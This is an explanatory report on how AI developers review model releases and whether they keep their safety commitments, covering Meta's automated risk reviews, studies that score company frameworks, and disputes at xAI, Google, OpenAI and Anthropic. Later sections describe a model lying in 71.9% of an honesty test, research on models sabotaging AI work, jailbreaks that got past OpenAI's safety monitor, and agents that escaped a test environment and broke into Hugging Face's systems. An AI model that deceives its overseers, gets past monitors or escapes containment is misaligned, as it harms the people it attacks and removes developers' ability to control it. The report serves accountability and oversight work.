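### Meta's move to automated decisions

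Until 2025, human reviewers carried out almost all of Meta's privacy and integrity reviews, which covered risks such as exposing personal data, harming children or spreading false information. A new feature could not reach billions of users until risk assessors approved it, so these reviewers could block a release, unlike the ethics workers who had to rely on persuasion.

According to the documents that Allyn and Bond obtained, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. The new process had four steps:

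1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. In most cases, an AI system returns an "instant decision" that lists the risks and the requirements for dealing with them.
3. The product team confirms that it has met the requirements.
4. The team launches the product, without waiting for a human reviewer unless the project involves new risks or the team asks for a review.

This process gives product teams a larger role in judging their own work. They describe the project, confirm their compliance, and in many cases decide whether anyone else should look at it. A team that does not recognise a new risk may also not realise that it needs a human reviewer. The process could make reviews earlier and more consistent, but it could also make them less independent and weaken reviewers' power to refuse a project.

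Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it audits the automated decisions. The internal documents showed that the company was considering automation in more sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* quoted Meta as saying it had invested more than $8 billion in its privacy programme, but that figure doesn't measure the quality of its reviews.

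Katie Harbath, who spent ten years in public policy at Facebook, told NPR that automating reviews could reduce duplicated work, as long as people kept checking the systems. Another former employee called the push for speed self-defeating, because outsiders who scrutinize new Meta products regularly find problems the company should have taken more seriously. That criticism partly applies to the old system too, since human reviewers had approved most of the products Meta had launched by then.

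Meta then cut staff in October 2025. The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025), citing the *New York Times*, put the number at more than 100 and said that most of the affected risk staff reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. Protti told staff in a memo that automation had made compliance "more accurate and reliable", so Meta needed fewer people in some roles, according to Business Insider reporting quoted in Molla's *Meta says it's replacing jobs with tech in new round of layoffs*. The cuts moved resources away from human review. They would matter less if the remaining experts had enough time for the difficult cases, but headcount alone cannot show whether they did.

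By March 2026 Meta had expanded its privacy review into a "Risk Review" programme that handles tens of thousands of reviews a year. Protti wrote that AI usually makes the first pass, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or serious problems. The software fills in forms, compares products with laws and company policies, and looks for problems in code as engineers write it. Meta wants manual work to be "the fallback".

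Protti emphasized human checking more than the 2025 documents did, but he did not say how many decisions the experts check. He wrote that the system finds risks earlier and produces better results, but he did not give an error rate or the number of launches it changed.

### What an audit of automated reviews could find

Meta's audits could provide some of the missing figures, but auditing a sample is different from having a reviewer approve every launch. Suppose a company automates 18,000 reviews a year. If auditors check 360 of those decisions at random and find four serious mistakes, their best estimate is about 200 serious mistakes across all 18,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 50 to 500.

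The auditors can correct the four mistakes they found, but the other faulty products stay on the market unless the company uses the audit results to improve the software or check more decisions. An audit after launch may also find a privacy problem only once it has affected users.

Even if the estimate of 200 mistakes were accurate, it would not show whether automation had made reviews worse, because human reviewers make mistakes too. A fair comparison would have the software and experienced reviewers assess the same projects independently, then ask a third group to judge the cases where they disagreed. Outsiders would need access to Meta's project files to run this test.

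Allyn and Bond reported an internal announcement that Meta's Irish headquarters would remain responsible for decisions about products and user data in the European Union. If Meta launches the same feature in Europe and elsewhere, researchers with access to both sets of reviews could also compare which process required more changes. They would have to allow for Europe's stricter laws, which might lead to more changes even if the reviewers were equally careful.

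## Scoring companies against their published commitments

Companies rarely publish how often their reviewers refuse a product, so outsiders often judge them by their public promises. Researchers break each promise into small questions, look for evidence on each, and add up the answers. The resulting percentage or grade makes companies easy to compare, but people can read it as a measure of whether a company's policy is good, whether the company followed it, or whether the policy changed a decision.

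### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to:

- test their models by attacking them (red-teaming)
- share information about risks
- protect their model weights
- reward outsiders who report flaws
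- mark AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do
- research risks to society
- support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The White House set up no system for checking whether AI companies kept their voluntary commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that made them. They first split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the original document. The promise to protect model weights became three indicators: whether the company stores the weights securely, has a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

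For each indicator, the researchers looked for evidence in documents the company had published by the end of 2024, such as blog posts, research papers and reports on its models. They used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed, but ignored leaks and press coverage. A company scored 1 if its documents showed that it had kept that part of the promise, and 0 otherwise.

Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 76% of them. Assigning ones and zeros at random, in roughly equal numbers, would produce about 50% agreement, so 76% is about midway between chance and perfect agreement. The whole team settled the remaining cases by discussion. Vague wording caused many of the disagreements. For example, the companies had promised to protect children without saying how.

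The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the first six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. But large developers might have published the same material without making any commitments. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report what they had done about each commitment, partly to show whether it had changed their behavior.

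Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 23%, because its tables give Palantir full marks on this commitment while its text gives the company zero.)

### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything. A company with a strict programme against insider theft may say nothing about it, because a detailed description could help a thief, and would then get the same zero as a company with no programme.

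If every point the researchers awarded was correct, each company's score is a minimum. By these indicators, OpenAI kept between 83% and 100% of its commitments, and Apple between 13% and 100%. The uncertainty is greatest for the companies that publish least, and the 70-point gap between OpenAI and Apple could mostly reflect a difference in how much they publish.

Secrecy is only a partial excuse, though. Anthropic disclosed that it had an insider-risk programme, and OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed that they controlled access to their weights. Other companies could probably reveal as much without helping an attacker.

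Some points were also easy to earn. The average score for marking AI-generated content was 92%, but half of the companies made no audio or image models and received full marks automatically. All 16 companies earned a point for belonging to a government-run consortium on AI safety. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

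The indicator most closely tied to release decisions was whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. Only Google and Inflection met it, partly because they had built safety assessments into their pre-launch process. OpenAI, the highest-scoring company, did not meet it, which means it had not published enough to show that its safety staff had the resources or authority to act on a risk.

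### Scoring the frameworks

Frontier safety frameworks are longer than the White House commitments, which were short and general, and researchers have proposed several ways to grade them. In 2024 Alaga and colleagues suggested grades from A to F on seven criteria, and Titus suggested nine broad criteria such as clarity, but neither paper graded any companies.

SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies risk management, published its first ratings the same year, based on all of a company's public documents, including research papers. It later rated only the frameworks, because a research paper may describe a single experiment rather than a lasting policy, and because large companies publish more papers. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that SaferAI was using 65 criteria by July 2025.

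In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025, last revised March 2026), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against the 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% on one it meets to the highest standard. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" doing something. The criteria vary in weight and fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance.

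One criterion covers how much risk the company is willing to accept. xAI received 50% for defining a limit of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, though it set no limit for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind received 10%. It referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those words, so two careful people could disagree about whether the same test results showed that a model had reached that point.

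Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from the other frameworks would score 51%.

The ranking depends partly on the weights. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point because of its high score for governance. If only the other three groups counted, OpenAI would lead by 33% to 29%, and the Emirati company G42 would fall from third place to fifth. Stelling and colleagues disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

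### Why company decisions are hard to predict

The frameworks are much clearer about how companies make decisions than about what would lead them to stop. Nine of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with development or deployment. But none scored above 10% for setting a numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as the share of attacks they must block, and none scored above 50% for its policy on halting work when safeguards fall short.

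An outsider may therefore know which executives will meet before a launch but not which test result would make them cancel it. Stelling and colleagues concluded that such vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will decide, judge whether its planned response would be adequate, or tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

Companies have some reason to be vague. Nobody knows exactly how to test for an ability that no model yet has, and a company that breaks a detailed promise may face legal action. A cautious company might score low because it keeps its strictest rules in internal documents and publishes only a loose framework, while a company that publishes a detailed framework and ignores it would score high.

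A company also gets credit under this method for having a rule, even if the rule is a bad one. A threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model can score as well as a sensible one, so the scores cannot be used to detect means–ends decoupling, in which a company follows its rules but the rules don't achieve their purpose.

Part of Cohere's low overall score of 8% comes from a disagreement about which dangers matter. METR noted that Cohere's and NVIDIA's frameworks emphasise risks in particular fields of use instead of focusing only on catastrophes. Cohere leaves out nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI, arguing that research on these risks is too immature. A reader who agrees would be less troubled by the low score than SaferAI is. Cohere did score 75% for ranking risks by their severity and likelihood, more than any other company.

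Stelling and colleagues gave their highest score to version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced with version 3.0 in February 2026.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more of what companies do. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. The index's fourth edition, Summer 2026, came out in July and is the latest listed on the institute's website.

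Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F, using 37 indicators in six areas. The experts included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth campaign group Encode. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert graded the areas closest to their field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades but did not publish the individual ones.

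Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The panel made its own judgements about safety frameworks, but it used SaferAI's indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence. Any agreement between the index and Stelling and colleagues is therefore not fully independent confirmation. In other areas, the panel considered results as well as promises, including how models performed on safety tests and what harm they had reportedly caused.

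Other indicators have less to do with how carefully a company releases its models. One is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. 2026 was the first year xAI did not answer the survey, and its grade fell from D to F. The panel had more serious reasons for criticising xAI, including reports that its chatbot Grok had generated sexual abuse images of children.

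### Weakened promises to pause

The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. According to GovAI's summary, Anthropic mainly defended its change by arguing that the risk depends on every leading developer and that a company that slowed down would fall behind. One panellist thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

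An exception for competition weakens a promise when a company is most tempted to break it, after a rival's release, as in the earlier calculation. Anthropic's framework still received a B−, the highest grade in that area, because the panel found it more detailed than the others. A framework can therefore keep a relatively high overall grade after a company has weakened the clause most likely to stop a release.

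The panel also could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. It identified a timing problem at OpenAI, which disclosed that its staff had been using a model widely for some time before some external testing finished. Testing that late can still change the public launch, but it cannot prevent harm from the earlier internal use.

### Objections to the grades

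Mistral, which received the lowest score, objected that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights. The company told Axios that its customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models and can add the safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). It also warned against letting a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else.

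Mistral has a point about some indicators. One measures whether a developer stops customers from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it, which is very hard once customers have the weights. But Mistral does not explain in its reply why it has no published safety framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, it is one of six companies that promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish one and have not. Publishing weights also makes a review before release more important, because the company cannot take the weights back if it discovers a danger later.

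A second objection is about who awards the grades. Axios pointed out that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several panellists are known for similar concerns. Other experts might put less weight on "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Six of the nine companies failed this area, and none scored above a D+.

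Based on the published averages, removing existential safety would raise Anthropic's approximate grade to a B− and OpenAI's to a C+, while Google DeepMind would keep its C. The three companies would stay in the same order, so their ranking does not depend on existential safety alone, though the panel's outlook would still affect the other five areas.

The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. His evidence was that more than half of them had answered it, after showing little interest at first. Their participation suggests that they care about their grades, but he gave no example of a company changing a release to improve its grade.

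### One company, several scores

The studies cover different years and documents, so the same company can do well in one and badly in another.

| Company | White House commitments kept, from documents to the end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade, Summer 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
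| Google | 77% | 20% (Google DeepMind) | C (Google DeepMind) |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Not scored | 16% | F |

OpenAI's 83% and 33% are compatible. The 83% means that OpenAI had published evidence of keeping most of a set of promises, which were fairly undemanding and so easier to score well on. The 33% means that its own framework lacked much of what an airline or a nuclear operator might put in a risk policy.

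The scores are also based on different evidence. Wang and colleagues gave no credit without published evidence, even if a company had done the work. Stelling and colleagues counted only what was in the framework, so OpenAI could not earn points for a good test it had described elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's panel could also use survey answers and news reports, but the institute could not verify what companies said about themselves and had to assume their official reports were truthful.

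### A perfect disclosure score and no changed releases

Seven of the indicators for the White House commitments measure whether a company publicly reports its model's capabilities, limitations, suitable uses, unsuitable uses, safety tests, risks to society, and the attacks that testers tried on it. Anthropic met all seven.

A hypothetical developer could do the same without changing any of its releases. Suppose it launches four models a year and publishes only their capabilities and the uses it forbids, which meets two of the seven indicators. It then hires two technical writers. Before each launch, managers choose the date, customers and safeguards as they always have. The writers then collect the test results and accurately describe the other five subjects.

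The developer's reporting score rises from 29% to 100%, and its overall score on the 30 indicators rises by 17 percentage points. The developer still releases every model on the planned date with the planned safeguards.

Meanwhile, a competitor still publishes only capabilities and forbidden uses. Its reviewers delay one of its four launches for three months to add monitoring, and restrict another to customers the company has vetted.

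| Company | Reporting indicators met | Reporting score | Releases that review altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, before hiring writers | 2 of 7 | 29% | 0 of 4 |
| Developer, after hiring writers | 7 of 7 | 100% | 0 of 4 |
| Competitor | 2 of 7 | 29% | 2 of 4 |

Someone who compared the two companies by their reporting scores would choose the one whose reviews had no effect. The example does not show that Anthropic's reviews have no effect, since a company can meet all seven indicators and also change its launches because of its reviews.

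Disclosure may still influence later decisions. Someone writing a model's report may ask for a test result and discover that nobody ran the test, or a hospital may read about the model's limitations and refuse to buy it until the developer fixes them. Disclosure also lets outsiders compare reports on different models, an opportunity they lose when companies publish less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a yearly rating by researchers at Stanford and other universities. Its average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), though part of the fall may be due to new criteria and newly rated companies.

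### Good, followed or decisive

The three questions need different evidence, and none of these scores answers the third.

| Question | Scores that help to answer it | What they cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Is the policy good? | Stelling and colleagues; the index's grades for safety frameworks | Whether thresholds are at the right level and safeguards work |
| Did the company follow it? | Wang and colleagues; parts of the index | What the company did but did not publish, and whether its own reports are true |
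| Did the policy alter a decision? | None directly | What the company would have done without the policy |

The second question is easiest to answer when a company has promised to publish something. Stelling and colleagues noted that xAI released its model Grok 4 without the report its framework had led outsiders to expect. Outsiders could see that the report was missing, but they would need access to xAI's records to check a promise about, for example, who could open a particular file on its servers.

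A company might write an excellent policy and then break it, or it might follow a policy that changes nothing because it requires only what the company already does.

A commitment can change a company's decision even if the company breaks it. Suppose a company's framework requires three months of extra testing for a dangerous model. Managers want to launch at once, but after an argument with the safety team they agree to wait one month, and in that month testers find and fix a serious flaw. The company broke its policy, so a compliance score should record a failure. Yet without the policy, it would have launched a month earlier with the flaw still in place.

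## Release commitments that were missed, reinterpreted or rewritten

Outsiders may struggle to prove that a developer has broken its own safety policy, because the developer wrote the policy, holds most of the evidence and usually decides what an unclear phrase means. Disputes about whether companies had kept their commitments began before most of them had a frontier safety framework, and the early ones mainly concerned OpenAI.

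### Three early disputes at OpenAI

In late 2022 Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India. Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed that a joint safety board would approve such tests of OpenAI's most capable models. In June 2024 the New York Times reported a former OpenAI researcher's claim that Microsoft had run the tests without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then acknowledged that they had included an early version of it and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

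OpenAI promised the White House in 2023 that it would test its models before release. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that staff had about a week to test GPT-4o for dangerous abilities, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The company had not promised to test for any particular length of time, so both accounts could be true.

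The third promise came in July 2023, when OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning AI systems much more capable than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team responsible had never received anything close to that share. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Because the pledge set no yearly minimum, the company could have given the team very little in the first year without clearly breaking the pledge.

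No court or regulator is known to have ruled on any of these disputes. All three became public through insiders and journalists, months or years after the decisions.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

The Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, has compiled many of the more recent cases. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sets out the group's allegations against xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

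By her account, xAI adopted an unusually precise rule in August 2025. It would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when a prompt gives it a reason to. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply to coding models.

xAI has half a case. MASK tests what a model claims in conversation, which may be a poor guide to how it behaves when it writes software. But that would have been a reason to write an exception, or a separate test for coding models, into the rule a week earlier. The rule was also meant to guard against losing control of a model, and Gallagher argued that this danger is greater with a model that acts on a computer than with one that only answers questions. A coding agent that falsely reports what it has changed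 could be hard to supervise.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. (Gallagher calls this the model's honesty rate, but she also places it just below the limit, so it must be the rate of lying.) If the test had 1,000 questions, the margin of error on that score would be about three percentage points either way, so xAI could not be confident that the model was really under 50%. And a model that lies in nearly half of such tests is hardly an honest one. The company met its rule, but the rule may have been too lax to serve its purpose.

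The rule was still precise enough that outsiders could see the problem with Grok Code Fast 1 just by comparing two numbers, but this did not stop the release. Nobody outside xAI was responsible for deciding whether coding models were exempt, and California's SB 53 did not take effect until January 2026.

### Google's Deep Think update

Google's framework commits the company to running new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

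The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When asked a further question, Google added that more safety evaluations it had carried out had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, and that the public had used that model for seven days without seeing an evaluation of it.

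The inference is plausible, but the timing alone does not prove it, because a company can have two improved products ready in the same month. The gap between the two scores also does not prove that the update was large, because Deep Think spends more computing time on each answer than Gemini 3 Pro does. A comparison with the previous version of Deep Think would be fairer, but Gallagher does not give one. ARC-AGI-2 also measures skill at puzzles, not dangerous capabilities.

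Google's first answer is still weak. Under the wording Gallagher quotes, the need for new evaluations depends on what an update can do, not on the name of the underlying model. If the new Deep Think was much more capable than the old one, it needed new evaluations even if it ran on Gemini 3 Pro.

The second answer is better because the quoted sentence commits Google to evaluate, not to publish. If Google ran additional evaluations before the launch, it may have met that commitment. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did without the date of the tests, the version of the model tested and the results. No outside body has examined the question.

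### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of "High"

OpenAI's documents are detailed enough to test the allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on 5 February 2026. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. At that level, version 2 of the Preparedness Framework says OpenAI must, among other things, "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards protect against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work while employees are using it.

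OpenAI was already using the model internally. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it had been monitoring internal use of such models for five months, but the monitor did not have to approve an action before the model took it. OpenAI acknowledged that this asynchronous monitoring would not prevent harm well enough for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

In the same section, OpenAI noted that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that any model with High cyber ability needed these safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without a person directing them. Future versions of the framework, it said, would make this clearer.

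The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore SB 53. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous. The commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher.

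Four passages in the framework bear on the question.

| Passage in the 2025 framework | What favours the critics | What favours OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cyber ability | Requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use and does not mention autonomy | Nothing in this passage |
| The risks behind those safeguards | Treats High cyber ability as dangerous in itself | Says that models could escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |
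| Responses to long-range autonomy | Calls for a misalignment report if a model is High in any category | Appears under the heading "potential response", in a row about autonomous models |
| Arguments that a misalignment report can make | Lists a lack of autonomy as one such argument | A model without autonomy might pass such a review easily |

The last passage is the most awkward for OpenAI, because if staff are meant to argue a lack of autonomy in a misalignment report, it is odd to treat that lack as a reason not to write one. The critics have the better reading of the text, but OpenAI's is not absurd and has some support from before the dispute. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had concluded only that High cyber ability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

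OpenAI's interpretation also depends on showing that the model lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown this ability in proxy evaluations and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. But OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and no score at which a model would count as having it. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

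The system card contains evidence for both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that it rarely deceived people covertly. But the US government's testers saw it make progress on hard cyber tasks for tens of hours. Apollo also scored its ability to sabotage AI research when instructed to at 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.66 for its predecessor, and warned that such gains weaken safety arguments based on what a model cannot do.

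OpenAI also used two standards of proof. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out. For autonomy, where its tests were weaker, it took the lack of a positive result as enough reason not to treat the model as High. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, its own interpretation of the framework would have required the safeguards.

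### What the High rating did change

The High rating also called for safeguards against misuse by customers, where the framework seems to have had more effect. OpenAI launched the model with an automated monitor that could block dangerous requests and answers. OpenAI also routed some risky traffic to a weaker model and asked customers who often did advanced security work to verify their identity. The company said these measures took months of work, which means much of the framework's effect came before the formal rating. Some of the measures might have existed without the framework, since a company has commercial reasons not to sell a hacking tool to criminals.

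Before the launch, testers spent 3,526 hours attacking the part of the monitor that judges whether a request is dangerous. They found six universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that consistently produced forbidden answers across a set of test requests. They also found 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have. The UK's AI Security Institute built another universal jailbreak in about ten hours. It defeated the safeguards on 78% of a set of forbidden requests when testers had up to 200 attempts at each.

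OpenAI decided not to delay the launch over the six jailbreaks, because it had other layers of protection and would fix the gaps later. The Safety Advisory Group found the safeguards sufficient. The decision may have been reasonable, since experts took a long time to find the jailbreaks and OpenAI could still ban an attacker's account. But the system card does not state what result would have stopped the release, so nobody outside the company can tell how close the model came to failing.

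Under its interpretation, OpenAI did not have to produce a full misalignment report, which would probably have been more demanding. To meet that requirement, the company might have had to build a monitor that could stop the model before it acted, or restrict its own engineers' use of the model until it had one.

Nobody has ruled on whether the interpretation was correct. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not comment on potential investigations, including whether one existed. Inside OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model when that is in doubt. Employees can report suspected violations, but the company itself investigates them.

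### The Hugging Face incident and the Critical threshold

The same questions returned in July 2026 after a much more serious incident, in which agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and on a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI later said that a research prototype it had never intended to release was mainly responsible.

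Under the framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two descriptions:

- It can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, from start to finish, when someone gives it only a general goal.

At this level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

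Several critics thought the prototype had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), Calvin said the model looked "awfully like" it met the definition. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed that it did on a plain reading, because the agents had worked independently over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

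Johnston also saw a weakness in the case. The flaws the agents used may not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. If so, the incident would not show that the model could exploit flaws of all severity levels. One breached company also does not amount to "many" critical systems. These are good objections to applying the first description, but the second mentions neither severity nor the number of targets. Whether the second applies would depend on whether the attack was new and whether Hugging Face was well protected, and the framework does not define either.

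OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. In its first public account of the incident (OpenAI, 2026), the company promised a thorough review with outside advisers, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. On 7 August, it gave a partial answer in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It said it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical, and that Astra had played no part in the breach.

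That statement did not mention the prototype. On 1 September OpenAI called Astra the first model it was designating as Critical, which implies that the prototype had not received that rating. OpenAI may have had good grounds for this, since one successful attack can depend on luck and a capability threshold concerns what a model can do reliably. But breaking into a real company is stronger evidence of capability than most laboratory tests, so OpenAI should have publicly explained its reasons for a lower rating.

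In the February dispute, OpenAI had argued that misalignment safeguards were necessary only for a model with both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy. The agents that later attacked Hugging Face reportedly operated on their own for days, and after the breach Johnston asked where the safeguards were.

A literal reader could defend OpenAI even here, because the framework requires those safeguards for large-scale internal deployment and the agents were taking a test. OpenAI can apply the framework during development, but only if its own forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk at that stage. The company's monitoring had a similar gap. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and large training runs, which it considered the most dangerous, and had not monitored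 every run in which a model used tools.

So OpenAI may have complied with the wording without protecting the activity that caused the harm. This would be means–ends decoupling, which a compliance audit might not have detected. The failure also went beyond drafting. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report on the breach described how the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping from test environments.

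The framework was also out of date by OpenAI's own standard. In April 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after concluding that Astra might have reached that level, it was still planning the revision. The April statement was weaker than a promise, but the delay meant that OpenAI had to work out how to respond to a Critical model while it was already developing one that might qualify.

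OpenAI has since changed its reviews. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate stages for research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. The company now monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. It also paused some training that summer, but did not describe the pause as a response to a Critical rating for the prototype.

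METR and Redwood Research assessed how the agents had behaved but did not rule on whether the prototype had reached the Critical threshold. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had misled the public about its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has decided whether the prototype was Critical.

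### Anthropic removes its promise to pause

OpenAI and xAI argued that their rules did not apply, whereas Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had been the best-known set of if-then commitments in the industry. In February 2026, version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause development when the company could not meet its safety thresholds.

A weaker condition replaced it. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy also relies more on disclosure, through Risk Reports and through Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the company's plans for safety work. Readers can learn more about Anthropic's reasoning from the Risk Reports than from the old thresholds, but the company can accurately describe a serious risk in a report without being obliged to act on it.

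Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and now works at Anthropic, gave one of the main reasons for the change. He wrote that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If staff found that a model had crossed certain thresholds, the company would have had to slow down at great commercial cost while its competitors kept building. According to Gallagher, Karnofsky considered the pressure real but did not believe it had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

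His account is rare insider evidence for the theoretical prediction that a severe penalty for a bad result discourages people from finding one. Deciding whether a model has a dangerous ability takes judgement, and the people deciding know what will follow from their conclusion. A rule that is strict on paper can therefore lead to more generous readings of the evidence. The damage would be hard to see from outside, because the published record would show a model below the threshold and a company in full compliance.

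Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, made a different argument, telling TIME that it did not make sense for the company to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". On this view, even if a promise to pause did not corrupt the tests, a pause by one company might only send its customers to a less careful one.

### Is an honest revision better than a promise nobody would keep?

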